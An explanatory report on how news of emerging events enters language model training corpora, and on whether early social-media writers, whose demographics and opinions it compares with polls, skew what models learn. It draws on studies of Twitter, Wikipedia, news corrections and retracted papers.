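# How new events enter language model training data, and whose discussion the models learn from

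## How does news of an event reach a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. It learns to do this, and learns most of what it can state about the world, from a huge body of writing that its developer gathers. Developers count this writing in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the largest models learn from more than ten trillion of them. The developer has to stop gathering text at some date before training and releasing the model, and people then ask it questions for months or years.

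Training on text collected up to a cutoff date works reasonably well for old subjects. On a long-running debate, such as the one over the death penalty, a model can learn from years of books, scholarship, court rulings and reference works. An emerging event is one so recent when collection stops that most of the analysis of it has not yet been written. The available text is mostly early discourse, meaning the posts, comments, news reports and blog entries of the first days and weeks. The worry is that this early writing comes mainly from social media users who differ from the people who shape longer debates, and that the model picks up their leanings. Whether it does depends on many steps between a post and the model's answer.

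### From a published page to a training corpus

For example, on 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suspended access to two of them to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Suppose someone posted a comment about the suspension on the evening it began.

First, a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves copies of the pages, has to find the comment. Most openly documented training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and saved 2.14 billion pages, about 0.7 billion of them from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The July crawl had ended on the 25th, according to Common Crawl's blog, so neither crawl could save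 a page that went up on 26 July and came down before 7 August.

Crawl coverage also changes for reasons unrelated to what people write. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, 2026) tracked three corpora built from Common Crawl and found that topics, grammar and vocabulary drift from year to year. Topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its list of addresses and the number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. A shift in one year's training text is therefore weak evidence by itself that the public conversation shifted.

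Large developers also run their own crawlers. European law now requires them to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and pages that the company's crawler collected up to about May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawling up to July 2026. Both companies say their crawlers stop at paywalls, so they can easily collect a free comment about an event but may need a license to get a newspaper's paywalled investigation of it. Anthropic reports such licenses, and OpenAI describes partnerships that can include unpublished archives. Both companies also train on some user conversations and on synthetic text, which is text produced by other models.

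An outsider cannot use these outlines to check whether a particular comment was included in the training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider named the websites it crawls, and that most providers using Common Crawl did not say which version they used. The best evidence about the later steps comes from Olmo 3, an open project whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage.

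*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering 252.6 billion web documents collected up to 31 December 2024. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, repetitive pages, and pages that were too short or too long, leaving about 38.8 billion documents. A one-line reaction on its own page would probably be removed as too short, but the same line could pass as part of a long discussion thread.

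Next the developers removed duplicates, which cut the collection to 9.7 billion documents. Where several pages were nearly identical, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. A hundred newspaper reprints of one agency report can therefore shrink to a single document, while the same complaint written by a hundred people in their own words remains as a hundred documents. Keeping the latest copy can favor a corrected article over its first version, but the crawl date is only the date the crawler fetched the page, so an uncorrected copy on another site may have the later date.

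A classifier then scored each surviving page for quality, based on whether it resembled sample questions, answers and chats more than ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. This is a form of reweighting, which makes some documents count more or less by changing how often they are sampled in training. What counts as quality is a choice, and Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological" in *Dolma*, which documents an earlier corpus from the same institute.

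In the last step, mixing, the Olmo developers combined web pages with academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Web pages made up roughly three quarters of the tokens. The developers chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would score best on a set of test tasks. The calculation did not include balance among viewpoints. The web pages ran to the end of 2024, but the dedicated copy of Wikipedia stopped in March 2023. Olmo 3 could therefore learn about an event in early 2024 from crawled posts and articles, including any Wikipedia pages in the crawl, but not from the dedicated copy.

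### From training to an answer

Training on this mixture is called pretraining. It is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word. For Olmo, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining continues next-word prediction on a smaller, more selective body of text, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers, worked reasoning and high-scoring web pages. These two stages produce a base model, which continues a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

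Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, teach it which of two answers people or other models prefer, and reward it for success on tasks. This can change how a model talks about an event without adding any new documents about it. Standing instructions, which developers call a system prompt, can do the same without any training. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, reported testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of political requests, with each pair making the same request from opposite sides. The model acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on the company's own site, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. The trained model was the same in both settings, so the training data cannot account for the difference. Studying the finished product alone therefore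 reveals little about how early discourse affected a model, and comparing base models is more informative.

A model can also get information about recent events from its system prompt or from live search, without being trained on it. Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt that recounts the June suspension and its end in a few sentences. The passage states that these events came after the model's training data and that the notice is its only source on them. It instructs the model to give a fair account rather than personal opinions, and to look for newer information when it can search. In live search, software fetches current web pages, and the model processes them together with the user's question. The pages affect that answer but do not change the model. Search selects sources in its own way, so they may have a different slant from the training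 data.

### Cutoffs and two kinds of recency

The stated cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data, but it can be inexact. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026, yet the company's training summary for the same model lists crawling into May and some data from as late as 6 August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the company considers the model well informed. For that model, both dates fall in June 2026. For Claude Opus 5, the reliable date is in May, although Anthropic acquired some of the model's data in July. The later data may not be news; it could be example answers or user conversations. Researchers therefore also estimate an effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge.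 It is often earlier than the stated cutoff.

The same event can be new for one model and old for another. Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoffs are February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. An event from December 2025 is missing from the first model, a few weeks old at the second's cutoff and half a year old at the third's. For Fable 5.1, training data that ends in June could include more than two weeks of argument about the suspension in the export-control episode but almost nothing about its end.

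"Recent" can mean that a text was written recently (calendar recency) or that the model was trained on it late in the training run (training-order recency). Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so last month's posts may appear anywhere in the run, and a ten-year-old mathematics page chosen for midtraining will come after nearly all of them.

Experiments can separate the effect of a text's date from the effect of the order in which a model trains on it. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of web text. Each model predicted text less well the further the text was from the model's own year, especially when the text came from later years. Since no model saw more than one year, these results concern only the text's date. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) held the facts fixed and changed their order. They invented 25,000 people with birthdays,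 employers and other details, and wrote records of each person for every year from 2000 to 2024. They then trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on all the records shuffled. The models trained in date order did well on the years they had just seen and forgot the rest, while the models trained on shuffled records did well on all years.

The order of training also shows up in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model went through six successive rounds of further training. Its average activations for the material from each round lined up in the order of training. None of this work measured opinions, but it does rule out assuming that the newest writing influences a model most just because it was written most recently.

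### The worry as a chain of four claims

A model's stance on an issue is a consistent tendency to support or oppose a position across many wordings of a question. A single answer does not establish one, because a small change of phrasing can produce a different reply. With the term fixed, the worry breaks into four claims:

1. The people who write about an event in its first days and weeks are unrepresentative in their views.
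2. Their text dominates what exists about the event when the developer stops collecting.
3. That text survives collection, filtering, the removal of duplicates and mixing, and so reaches the model.
4. Training on it moves the model's stance.

Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false. Early writers might be unusual, but filters might discard most of their posts. Or early writers might dominate the training data but hold roughly the same mix of views as everyone else, in which case their dominance would not distort the balance of views in the data.

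The first three claims can be combined in a formula. Let *e* be the share of training text on an event that comes from early writers, *a* the percentage of that text in favor of some position, and *b* the percentage in favor in both the remaining text and the comparison group. Support in the training text as a whole then differs from support in the comparison group by *e* × (*a* − *b*) percentage points. Suppose 70% of early text favors a new law, compared with 50% of both the remaining text and the comparison group. If early text makes up 80% of what exists at the cutoff, 66% of the total is in favor, a difference of 16 points. If filtering and mixing reduce the early share to 30%, support in the total falls to 56% and the difference to 6 points.

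The fourth claim has no such formula. A model might reproduce the proportions of views in its training text or favor the majority view. Or it might treat the new issue like a similar older one and base its position on that. Post-training may then teach the model to decline to take sides, whatever the base model had learned.

### Skewed compared with whom?

The figure *b* in that sum has to be based on some group's views, and the choice of group can determine the verdict. Early posts about the June suspension might match the views of a platform's users quite closely, since those users wrote them, and still be far from the views of the general public, most of whom had never used either model. A third possible standard is the views of specialists in export law. That standard is sensible for judging what the controls required, but less obvious for judging whether the government should have imposed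 them, because expertise settles less of that question.

The worry contrasts early discourse with long-running debate, which suggests comparing early writers with later ones. This is also the hardest comparison to make fairly, because people who write a year after an event know how it turned out. A gap between their views and the early ones may come from new information as well as from a change in who is writing. To separate the two, a study would have to follow the same people over time or compare different groups at the same moment.

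A skew in who speaks is also different from a factual error. If every early comment on the suspension came from programmers who had lost a tool they relied on, the comments could all be accurate and the collection would still be skewed. People in a perfectly representative sample of the public could still repeat a wrong date for the order. One reliable document can correct the date, but a developer can correct the skew only by finding text from other people or giving more weight to the little such text already in the corpus.

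## Who writes about a new event first?

The first of the four claims is that early writers are unrepresentative. The worry also rests on the assumption that they are mostly on social media, which is easier to test because posts and news articles are timestamped.

### Which channel is first

In *Facebook, Twitter and Google Plus for Breaking News* (2014), Osborne and Dredze took 28 events from Wikipedia's page for December 2013, including the legalization of cannabis in Uruguay and the death of the actor Peter O'Toole. For each, they searched by hand for the earliest report from a news organization, on Twitter, on Facebook and on Google Plus, which has since closed. The average delay behind the first report was 0.54 hours for news organizations, 2.36 hours for Twitter, almost ten hours for Facebook and fourteen for Google Plus. News organizations were first, or tied for first, on 22 events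 and Twitter on nine. For five news reports with no usable time stamp, the researchers used the time of the post that mentioned the report, so a few of the ties are assumptions.

Twitter has since become X, and newer networks such as Bluesky and Threads have appeared. In *Same Pipeline, Opposite Conclusions*, Bazyari, Liu and Moran (2026) asked the question again for two sets of events. The first was 50 events with a US connection from Wikipedia's current events page for 12 April to 11 May 2026, chosen because their articles drew the most readers. The second was 109 events from Polymarket, a site where people trade on what will happen. For the Polymarket events, the researchers treated the hour of heaviest trading as the time of the news. They searched one commercial archive of posts and articles for the earliest mention of every event on each of nine channels.

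For the Wikipedia events, news articles came before X posts by a median of 21.6 minutes. For the Polymarket events, the median gap was about one second.

The choice of events explains most of this. Wikipedia's editors list events they judge notable, and Bazyari and colleagues point out that newsrooms have alerts and half-written copy ready for such stories. Of the 16 Polymarket events that allowed a comparison, 13 were sports fixtures. Reporters and fans watch a match at the same time, and trading peaks at kickoff or the final whistle, so neither group learns the news first. A study of local emergencies, for example, might find a third answer, since a bystander with a phone can post before any reporter arrives.

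Both samples are also very small. An event counted only if the archive held both a news article and an X post about it, which left six of the 50 Wikipedia events and 16 of the 109 from Polymarket. News came first in all six, by between 7 and 54 minutes, but one of the six concerned the Texas floods of 2025, so its "first" report, in spring 2026, covered a new development in an old story. In the Polymarket set, X had its two longest leads, of more than two hours and more than nine hours, because the search had picked up posts from before the matches. The archive contained nothing on 12 of the 50 Wikipedia events, even though these were among the most widely read, so its earliest item about an event may well not be the first one published.

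In both sets, though, the earliest mention of roughly three in ten events appeared on Bluesky, YouTube, Instagram or a public Facebook page, so comparing only X and the news misses a good part of the early text.

A lead of twenty minutes hardly matters for training data, since the crawler may arrive weeks later. Who writes the most in the following days matters more, but neither study measured that. The tweets Osborne and Dredze collected averaged about ten words, so one 800-word news article holds as much text as 80 of them. But Mitchell and Hitlin (2013), in *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion*, counted nearly 14 million tweets about Barack Obama's re-election in the two days after the vote. At ten words each, that is as much text as about 175,000 such articles.

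Some of this text also repeats what journalists have reported. Osborne and Dredze found that 68% of public Facebook posts were shares of existing posts, and that Facebook and Google Plus users mostly passed on stories from news organizations.

### People who post before a topic trends

Twitter lists a topic as trending when its use suddenly jumps, so the people who posted about it before then are early writers in a fairly strict sense. *Who Makes Trends?* (Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues, 2017) is a study of these users, whom the researchers call the topic's promoters. They recorded the list of US trends every five minutes from July to September 2016 and collected a random 1% of all tweets over the same months.

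Twitter does not publish its users' age, sex or race. The researchers ran profile photographs through Face++, a face recognition program that estimates all three, and kept the users whose picture showed exactly one recognizable face. This left about 1.7 million people in the United States, out of roughly 4 million with a usable picture. They limited the analysis to the 1,430 trending hashtags that had at least 100 promoters among these users.

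For 88% of these trends, the promoters' mix of gender, race and age differed significantly from that of all the US Twitter users in the data. The mix differed significantly by gender in 61% of trends, by race in 80% and by age in 77%. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5% of trends, so the finding that promoters are usually unrepresentative looks solid. These percentages don't measure how large the typical difference is or whether the same groups were overrepresented each time. For gender, the direction was split almost evenly, with men overrepresented among the promoters in 53% of trends and underrepresented in the other 47%.

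The researchers borrowed a rule from US employment law and counted a group as under-represented in a trend if its share of the promoters was less than 80% of its share of Twitter users. Women were under-represented more often than men, although they were the majority of users. Black and Asian users, teenagers, and people aged 40 to 64 were also under-represented more often. Black women aged 40 to 64 were under-represented most often.

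That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a small group can easily fail the test by chance. If age was unrelated to race and gender, middle-aged Black women made up about 0.7% of the users in the data. About half of all random draws of 100 users would then include none of them, and each of those draws would count as under-representation under the rule.

Inferring demographics from photographs also introduces errors. Three volunteers labeled 100 of the photographs, and Face++'s labels matched the majority's for gender in 88% of cases, for race in 79% and for age group in 68%. The age figure rises to 83% if people near a boundary can count in either group. If the three kinds of error are independent, the program put fewer than half of the users in the right combination of gender, race and age. These errors affect the promoters and the comparison group alike, so they should mostly make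 real differences look smaller, and they are unlikely to explain the earlier 88% figure. But they make the figures for narrow groups hard to trust. The data also leave out users whose profile picture is something other than a person, such as a cartoon or a dog.

Once a topic was on the list, the people who took it up were closer to the average Twitter user than its promoters had been. This suggests that the first people to discuss a topic are less typical than those who join soon afterward. Some of the change may reflect group size, however. The measure was the distance between a group's makeup and that of all users, which tends to shrink as a group grows, even if its members come from the same pool as before.

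Even the users who posted later came from a younger population than the US as a whole. Face++ estimated that 61% of the Twitter users were between 20 and 39, compared with 27% of US residents, and that 9% were between 40 and 64, compared with 33%.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure opinions, and many of their trends were about pop singers and television shows. Their case studies give the best hint that demographics are related to views. After a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas in July 2016, Black users made up 10% of the promoters of #DallasPoliceShootings and 39% of the promoters of #BlackSkinIsNotACrime. The second group was small, and its percentages are consistent with as few as 57 people. Both hashtags were part of the early discussion of the same few days, so a developer who collected only one would get a different mix of people from a developer who collected only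 the other.

### Early reaction compared with the polls

Mitchell and Hitlin, of the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, spent about a year comparing opinions on Twitter with national polls for eight political events. Software sorted the statements in public tweets about each event into positive and negative. They used at most three days of tweets per event, and the polls came from around the same time. Hindsight therefore cannot explain a gap between the two, which has to come from who was speaking or how people speak on Twitter.

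Mitchell and Hitlin give full figures on both sides for three of the events. The last two columns of the table leave out neutral answers, which makes the numbers easier to compare.

| Event | Twitter, positive / negative | Poll, positive / negative | Twitter, positive share of those taking a side | Poll, positive share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling against California's ban on same-sex marriage, February 2012 | 46% / 8% | 33% / 44% | 85% | 43% |
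| Obama's re-election, November 2012 | 77% / 23% | 52% / 45% | 77% | 54% |
| Obama's State of the Union address, January 2012 | 21% / 40% | 42% / 27% | 34% | 61% |

(The poll on the court ruling covers only people who had heard of it.)

Tweets were far more favorable than public opinion to the ruling and to Obama's victory. They were also harder on his opponent, Mitt Romney, after the candidates' first debate, which most voters thought Romney had won. But tweets about Obama's State of the Union and second inaugural addresses were much more critical of him than the public was. Tweets and polls roughly agreed on Romney's choice of Paul Ryan as his running mate and on the Supreme Court's decision to uphold Obama's health care law. The eighth event, John Kerry's nomination as secretary of state, drew comparatively few tweets.

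These gaps are large enough to matter in the formula for combining early and later text. If tweets like these made up 80% of the text on an event and the rest matched the polls, support in the whole collection would be 34 points too high for the court ruling and 21 points too low for the State of the Union address.

The makeup of Twitter's users cannot explain both errors. In 2012, 57% of the adults who posted news on Twitter were Democrats or leaned that way, against 46% of the public, and half of them were under 30, against 23% of all adults. Such a group should have liked the president's speech. Mitchell and Hitlin argue that different people comment on different events, so the users who celebrated the marriage ruling were probably not the ones who commented on the speech. This is plausible, although they did not identify who wrote the tweets. Their data would also fit a general habit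 of complaining on Twitter. Negative comments far outnumbered positive ones for both candidates throughout the fall campaign, and such a habit would make almost any speech look unpopular.

The method has faults as a measure of public opinion. The software counted statements, so someone who posted fifty times could count fifty times, and the count included teenagers and people outside the United States. For studying training data, though, statements are a better unit than people, because someone who writes fifty times as much supplies fifty times as much text.

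### Who uses the platforms now, and who posts

All of this evidence on early posters and their views is about Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The newest figures on American users come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 5,511 adults between January and June of that year. The table gives the percentage of each group who say they ever use each platform. The party columns include independents who lean toward that party.

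| Platform | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Men | Women | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 70% | 69% | 59% | 63% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| TikTok | 37% | 65% | 11% | 31% | 43% | 33% | 42% |
| Reddit | 25% | 40% | 6% | 27% | 23% | 20% | 32% |
| X | 18% | 31% | 7% | 23% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Platform use also varies by education. Pew Research Center found that 36% of college graduates use Reddit, compared with 12% of people with a high school education or less. For TikTok, the figures are 28% and 43%. The latest figures for the two newest networks, Threads and Bluesky, are a year older. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that 8% of adults use Threads and 4% use Bluesky, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to use either one.

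Of these platforms, only Facebook has users who come close to a cross-section of American adults. It is also where the most people get news. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), based on an August survey, reports that 40% of adults regularly get news on Facebook, 20% on TikTok, 10% on X, 9% on Reddit and 1% on Bluesky. X is small, but 57% of its users regularly get news there, a share that only Facebook matches.

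Most users read and do not write. Pew Research Center found that in the summer of 2021, the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter produced 97% of all tweets by American adults. After Musk bought Twitter, the most active fifth produced 98%, according to Pew's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site in the Elon Musk era* (2023), which means that an average member of that fifth posted nearly 200 times as much as an average member of the rest. Similarly, Bestvater (2024), in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, found that a quarter of adult users made 98% of the public videos and that about half had never posted one.

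So the people who write most of the text on a platform can be very different from its typical users. Age is the clearest example. Twitter's users were young, but Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* found that people aged 50 and over wrote 78% of the political tweets by American adults in the year to May 2021. That age group made up only 24% of users, according to *Pew: one-third of tweets from US adults are political*, an article about the same research on the trade site The Media Leader. The average user aged 50 or over therefore wrote about eleven times as many political tweets as the average younger user. The 2016 data fit this pattern. Middle-aged users were scarce among the promoters of trends in general, but most of the hashtags that Chakraborty and colleagues listed as dominated by this age group were about the presidential campaign.

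The people who post about politics also feel more strongly about it. Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used a large national election survey that asks people how warmly they feel toward each party. In both 2020 and 2024, the wider the gap between someone's ratings of the two parties, the more often that person posted about politics, on both Facebook and Twitter.

### How X changed after 2022

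The same survey data show that a platform's partisan leaning can change quickly. Törnberg grouped respondents by their vote for president and weighted each by how often they said they posted about politics, to approximate what a reader of the site would see. In 2020, the posts on Twitter leaned Democratic by about 56 percentage points. By 2024, they leaned modestly Republican, a swing of about 73 points. Facebook, measured the same way, moved only a little toward Republicans.

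This happened because Democrats and nonvoters posted far less, while Republicans' volume stayed fairly steady. The total on the site fell by almost half. Many of the Democrats were still there, and Törnberg found that X's users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, so a count of users would have missed most of the change.

The exact size of the swing is uncertain. Respondents reported their habits in broad categories, and Törnberg had to convert each category into a number, such as 20 posts for people who said they posted several times a day. The estimate also rests on the minority of respondents who post about politics on X. But the direction is hard to doubt, because Pew's surveys at first showed use of X shifting the same way. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans said they used the site. Two years later, Gottfried and Park found 19% and 24%. In the 2026 survey the parties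 are almost level again, as the table shows, mainly because fewer Republicans report using X. That decline may be real or partly sampling error, and there are no figures like Törnberg's yet for who was posting in 2026.

Democrats and Republicans also posted in different ways. Pew Research Center found that in the months after the sale, half of all tweets by Democrats were retweets, which repeat someone else's words, while 61% of tweets by Republicans were replies, which are usually new text. If a developer removed duplicates from a full collection of tweets from that time, as the Olmo developers did with web pages, this would discard more of what Democrats had posted, even if the developer had no political aim and the software did not filter by opinion.

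### What stays the same and what does not

Some of the skew seems to be a lasting feature of these platforms. In every survey and every year, a small minority writes nearly all the posts, and on political subjects this minority is more partisan than the public. Törnberg found that posting on X had become slightly more even by 2024, but there is no sign in the data that most users will soon start posting. The early posts about the next event will probably again come from a few people with strong feelings about it.

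It is much harder to guess which side those people will be on. The side changed from one event to the next in 2012, while the site and its users stayed much the same, and it changed on the same site between 2020 and 2024. It also depends on the platform. Törnberg found that in 2024 Reddit and TikTok still had the largest Democratic leads among their users, while X was close to even. These slants might partly cancel out in a corpus with text from several platforms, but not if the crawler could reach only one of them.

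The first claim in the chain is therefore well supported on who the early posters are, at least in the United States and on Twitter, where nearly all of the evidence comes from. The evidence about their opinions is weaker, because it comes mainly from one comparison of eight events, all more than a decade old and all about national politics, where people have already chosen sides. Early posters' opinions could follow a different pattern when an event fits no existing party line.

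The suspension of the two Claude models in June 2026 is an event of that kind. One could not tell from Pew's figures for X or Reddit whether the first comments favored the export controls, because the people with a reason to comment were a particular subset of those users. Weighting the authors in a collection to match the public would have the same problem, since weights for age and party cannot correct for people's choice of whether to comment.

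## How does the written record of an event change over the years?

The second claim in the argument is that early text still makes up most of what has been written about an event when the developer stops collecting data. Whether this is true depends on how old the event is by then and whether people have kept writing about it.

### From the first hour to the fifth year

One example is the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, which began in the early hours of 14 June 2017. An hour later, the record consisted of the first short news reports and posts and videos from people who could see the building. Within a week it also included interviews with survivors, opinion columns about cladding and social housing, and a Wikipedia article. Police estimated that week that 79 people were dead or missing and presumed dead, but the final toll was 72.

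A year after the fire, a public inquiry was just starting to hear evidence. In October 2019 it published its first report, which covered the night of the fire. After five years there was a body of engineering and social research, but the inquiry was still holding hearings. Its final report came out in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire, and covered why the building was so dangerous and who was responsible. A model whose training data ended in June 2018 could have learned from a great deal of reporting and argument about the causes, but not from any official findings on them.

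Most events never become the subject of a government inquiry, as disasters and scandals sometimes do, or of scholarly books, which cover events that turned out to matter. The posts and articles of the first week may be all that anyone ever writes about a minor controversy, in which case early text will dominate its record at every later cutoff too.

News articles also change after publication. *NewsEdits* (2022), a study of these revisions, describes how reporters quickly publish a short draft and expand it as they learn more. At outlets known for breaking news, the median time to an update was under two hours. The revisions went beyond copy-editing, since the sentences that reporters added or deleted were more likely than unchanged ones to contain events, quotes or the main point of the story. But a post that quotes the first version keeps the old text after the article is updated.

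### How quickly attention fades

*The speed of news in Twitter (X) versus radio* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024) directly compares a fast medium with a slower one. It uses 517,000 hours of American talk and public radio and 26.6 million tweets from three two-month periods between September 2019 and February 2021. About a tenth of the tweets came from some 2,800 journalists and politicians, and the rest were a random sample of all tweets. The researchers used software to group tweets and stretches of radio speech on the same subject into 1,694 events, then measured how long after the start of an event each mention came.

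Discussion rose and fell faster on Twitter than on the radio. As a check, the researchers also chose ten events by hand, such as Bernie Sanders's withdrawal from the 2020 presidential race, and counted mentions over four days. The average mention by journalists and politicians on Twitter came about 18 hours after the start, compared with about 28 hours on the radio. The main exception was COVID-19. In March and April 2020, ordinary users' tweets about the pandemic did not fade like those about other news, because people were posting about their own lives.

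The researchers also used a language model to score the text for tone. The random sample of tweets was the most negative and outraged, radio was the least, and the journalists and politicians on Twitter were in between. Outrage declined with time on Twitter and rose on the radio, mostly because stories that caused outrage lasted longer on the radio than on Twitter. When the researchers compared each event only with itself over time, they found no trend that met their very strict threshold. The study therefore gives little reason to think that posts from an event's first hours are angrier than later posts about the same event. The posts are angrier than talk radio, but talk radio is quite different from the inquiry reports and scholarship that come later.

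Social media discussion has also become shorter-lived. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, analyzed about 43 billion tweets and found that hashtags stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked about as high as before, but rose and fell faster. Reddit comments, Google searches and cinema ticket sales showed a similar change, while citations of scientific papers and traffic to Wikipedia pages hardly sped up.

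Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. A topic grows because people imitate each other, loses its appeal as material about it piles up, and gives way to newer topics. If people produce and consume posts faster, each topic in the model peaks at the same height but rises and falls more steeply, as on Twitter. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that imitation and boredom may matter less for encyclopedias and science.

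Attention to papers, patents, songs and films tends to fade in two phases over the years. It drops quickly while it depends on people talking about them, then much more slowly once it depends on written records.

These measurements show how much people write, read or cite at a given moment. A training corpus can include anything still online, so posts from the first week may count in full long after most people have lost interest. Their share falls only if other people keep writing about the event. If early text makes up 80% of the record, later text has to grow more than ninefold to bring that share down to 30%.

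### How Wikipedia covers breaking news

Wikipedia's first account of an event is also part of the early discussion, although the site looks like a source of later, more considered text. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2017) compared Wikipedia's edit history with 20 years of *The New York Times* and found that Wikipedia typically covered news events after a very short delay. Almost 20% of the outside references on pages about people, places and other subjects were news articles. A Wikipedia article from the first week after an event is therefore likely to be mostly a summary of that week's journalism.

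The written record of an event can be confused. In 2011, the article on the Japanese earthquake gave contradictory death tolls and tsunami heights in different places, according to MediaShift (2011). One editor fixed the death tolls by building a template, so that changing a number once changed it throughout the page.

In *Staying in the Loop*, Keegan, Gergle and Contractor (2012) studied how editors work under these conditions, using 229 articles about airline accidents between 1990 and 2009. Editors had started 76 of the articles within 96 hours of the crash. The same people tended to keep returning to these articles and revising one another's work. Articles about older crashes more often had a long chain of people who each made one change and left. Over time, editing on the 76 articles came to resemble editing on the articles about older crashes. Keegan and colleagues recorded who edited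 after whom, but did not check whether the articles had become more accurate.

Open conflict among editors can also settle quickly. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) describes earlier research on articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That research found that editors undid each other's changes unusually often in the first week, but the rate returned to normal within two weeks. Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced editors, who described disruptive editing by supporters of both sides. English Wikipedia responded by restricting editing on the whole subject to accounts with more than 500 edits and at least 30 days on the site. Its editors had already agreed before the invasion not to cite most Russian state media.

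An article can become stable without becoming neutral, however. Heather Ford, who spent ten years studying the article on the Egyptian revolution of 2011, describes its history in The Conversation. An Egyptian democracy activist published the first draft on 25 January, hours after the protests began, and within a day it had 42 more editors and 130 edits. Experienced editors resisted attempts to change the title from "protests" to "revolution". When President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February, many new editors joined, and someone changed the title two hours later, while editors were still discussing the change. Another editor then renamed the article on Tunisia's uprising to match.

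Most of the article's editors supported the revolution. Ford found that they shaped the account by choosing and framing facts, not by inventing them. The army took power in 2013, but more than a decade after the protests, search engines were still presenting facts from the article as the standard account. The people who happened to be there that evening chose the title, and nobody had to choose it again, though it might have ended up the same anyway because many newspapers were also calling the protests a revolution.

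### Do corrections travel as far as first reports?

Retracted papers provide some of the clearest evidence of how a written record changes, because journals retract papers publicly and on a known date. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterward without mentioning it. Citations in these two groups stayed up for a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a warning to the text.

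Shi and colleagues also review research on other online platforms, which found that retracted papers often get more attention than other papers, but that much of that attention comes before the retraction. On Wikipedia, editors corrected a citation sooner if a bot had flagged it or if the paper had attracted more attention on Twitter, and later if other scholars had cited the paper often. Other documents are most likely to repeat the claims of heavily cited papers, so removing such a paper from a corpus would still leave many copies of its claims.

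Errors are also more likely to be corrected when more people see them. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) compares the most-viewed articles with randomly chosen ones. The popular articles had 9.6 times the odds of improving on a measure of unreliable sources, and 2.65 times the odds on a measure of missing references. Formally classifying a source as unreliable helps too. After Wikipedia's editors began keeping a list of unreliable sources in 2018, references to a source disappeared sooner once it was on the list.

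News corrections may work better than retractions because a newspaper can change the article itself. But this corrects only one copy, and the people who shared the first version have usually moved on to another subject within a day or two.

### An example: where did COVID-19 come from?

The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is still disputed. The two main hypotheses are that it passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and that it escaped from a laboratory there. Someone who read only what was available at the time would have reached different conclusions in 2020, 2021 and 2025.

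In the first weeks of 2020, most news reports linked the COVID-19 outbreak to the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. People on social media proposed other explanations, including a laboratory accident and a biological weapon. In February, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning theories of an unnatural origin. In March, five scientists argued in *Nature Medicine* that nobody had engineered the virus and that no laboratory scenario was plausible. At the end of April, the US intelligence agencies agreed that the virus was not man-made, but said they were still investigating a possible laboratory accident.

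A reader limited to this material would probably have concluded that the virus came from an animal and that the laboratory theory was a fringe idea. This impression would have come from journals and major newspapers, while opinion on social media was more varied. Whichever hypothesis is correct, a developer who threw out the posts and kept only the most authoritative documents would therefore have ended up with a more one-sided collection.

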